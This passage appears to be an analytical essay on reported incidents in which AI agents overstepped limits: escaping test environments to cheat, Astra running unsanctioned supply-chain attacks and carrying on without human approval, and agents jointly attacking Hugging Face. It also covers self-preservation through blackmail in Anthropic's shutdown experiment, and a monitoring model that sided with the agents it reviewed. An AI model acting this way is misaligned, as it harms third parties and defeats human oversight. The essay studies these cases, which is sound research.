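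AISI partly blames its own set-up for what happened. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because it thought models with alignment training didn't need to be told. But in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. In October AISI published "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident", a follow-up about why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack, so it evidently doesn't blame the set-up for everything.

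### Incidents at other companies

According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported incidents similar to those at OpenAI and AISI, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

An AI agent can cheat on a test without realising that it is affecting anyone outside the test. For example, if its instructions implied that everything it could reach was part of the exercise, it would have some reason to treat a real company's server as a practice target. Attacking the server under that mistaken belief would not show that the agent was indifferent to the people affected. How it responded to signs that the server was real would be better evidence.

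### Out-of-scope targets in simulation

In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models did. Supply-chain attacks target software that other programs rely on.

This doesn't necessarily mean that Astra gives other people less weight than its predecessors do, because a more skilled agent may notice openings that a weaker one misses. Suppose two models would each attack whenever they saw a way to do it, but one sees a way in 40% of runs and the other in 10%. The first attacks four times as often, although both are equally willing. The number of attacks matters to the possible victims, but to compare how much weight the models give to other people, we'd need to know how often each saw an opportunity and passed it up.

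*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, cites OpenAI's documentation of independent tests with simulated attacks. In some runs, Astra asked for permission, received no approval from a human and carried on anyway. It must have recognised in some sense that the action needed permission. It might have cared about the answer but put the task first, or it might have asked only because agents usually ask.

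### Tests that vary the motive

Unlike incidents, experiments let researchers change one thing at a time. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies and gave each a harmless business goal. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon.

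The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal and whether the company was going to replace the model. When both conditions held, many models usually blackmailed the executive. Some models did harm when only one condition held. When neither held, the models almost never did harm. So these models responded to incentives much as an indifferent system would if the argument about obstacles is right, rather than harming people at random or for the sake of harm.

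One result doesn't fit that explanation so well. Some models resorted to blackmail even when the researchers said that the replacement would have the same goal. A system that cared only about its goal would lose very little from such a replacement. The models may have been imitating how people and fictional computers behave when threatened, which would be dangerous for a different reason.

The models often acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong before they went ahead, so ignorance of the harm can't explain what they did. Telling them not to harm people greatly reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it. This suggests the instruction influenced their behaviour, but less than the goal did. However, a model might follow such an instruction without caring about the person it protects.

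Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the cases where it said it thought the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it said it thought it was in a test. This is evidence against the idea that models misbehave only because they think they are playing a part. It isn't conclusive, since a model already inclined to blackmail might also be more inclined to say that the situation was real.

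The scenario was also very contrived. It put the affair and the shutdown next to each other in a short set of emails and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. The researchers acknowledged both problems. The model may have taken the affair's inclusion as a cue to use it. Because the victim was an obstacle to the model, the experiment also doesn't show how models treat bystanders who have no power over them.

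*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, by Yufei He and colleagues (2025), tested for instrumental goals more directly, using a set of tasks to compare models trained mainly by reinforcement learning with models trained mainly on human preferences. In one case, a model given the task of making money tried to copy itself, though nobody had asked it to. This is some evidence that a language model can arrive at Omohundro's instrumental goals from an ordinary assignment. But copying itself in a test needn't hurt anyone, so we can learn little from this result about how much weight AI systems give to people.

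### Models that behave better

OpenAI's own tests of Astra suggest the opposite of AISI's. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI also found it significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls in realistic browsing and office tasks. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, but the tests may still be accurate.

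The two sets of results can both be right. Getting around a control may save an agent a few minutes in an office task but be the only way to succeed in a very hard hacking challenge. A more skilled agent also gains more from a risky shortcut, because it is more likely to make the shortcut work. To use invented numbers, suppose that a shortcut would harm five people and that Sol gives each a weight of 0.01. If the shortcut adds only 3 percentage points to Sol's chance of success, Sol refuses, because 0.03 is less than the five people's combined weight of 0.05. Astra might give each person twice the weight and still take the shortcut if it added 20 points to its chance of success, because 0.20 is more than the combined weight of 0.10. Developers could therefore make each new model more considerate than the last and still see it do more harm in the hardest tasks.

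Agents also stayed within bounds in 112 of AISI's 122 runs, and five of the seven models did nothing on AISI's list in their combined 44 runs. If those 44 runs had been independent and equally risky, we could be about 95% confident that the group's true rate of such behaviour was below 7%. That is reassuring for a single task, but even at a rate of 1%, a company that ran thousands of such tasks could still expect many incidents.

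The proportion of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack depends on which agents we count. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% of them joined. But most of the others never found the message board, so they didn't have the same opportunity to join or the same contact with other agents. Of the roughly 1,200 that did find it, nearly 60% joined, and the rate was over 90% among those already using the board when the attack started. The 3.5% figure is the better guide to how often an agent might end up in such an attack, while the two higher rates better show how agents behave once others are planning one.

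### The human share

People also made these incidents much easier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. OpenAI says the agents first sent one another unexpected messages in May. In early July, their activity caused an outage in an internal system. OpenAI paused some evaluations, wiped the messages and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, a new group of agents had found one another.

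Mistakes like these explain how the agents got the opportunity to do harm. If a bank leaves its vault open overnight, we can blame the bank, but most passers-by still wouldn't take the money, and we learn something about anyone who does. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions in ExploitGym to use only the intended weakness. An impossible task is more of an excuse, because it put the agents under pressure that few ordinary jobs involve. People will also set impossible tasks by accident again, because they can't always tell in advance which tasks are possible.

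The attack on Hugging Face and AISI's incident both happened in tests of hacking skill, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Assigning an agent to break into something removes one common reason for it not to break into things. These cases are therefore poor evidence of how often an agent that books travel or edits spreadsheets harms third parties.

### Why the transcripts can't settle it

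Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not state explicitly that an agent's behaviour was deceptive, though it plainly was. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without an explanation.

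Even a complete transcript is limited evidence of motive. A model's chain of thought can omit a reason, or include an ethical worry that has no effect on what the model does next. OpenAI says that auditors need methods beyond reading this text. According to The Decoder, METR has asked AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate what "motives" underlay the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced those motives.

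For the attack on Hugging Face, the most useful experiment would be to rerun agents from the moment they decided whether to join, with only the target changed. It could be an abandoned server in one version and a server holding a working hospital's records in the other. The information about the scorer would be equally valuable in both versions, and the chance of getting caught would be the same. If 90% of agents joined whatever the target was, that would be strong evidence of indifference, provided they understood and believed what they read. If 90% attacked the abandoned server and 70% the hospital's, at least some of them would be taking the effect on people into account. About 60 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a difference of that size.

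Nobody has reported such an experiment on the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident and cut off its own researchers' access. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the attack, and that model is still available, so researchers could try the experiment on it.
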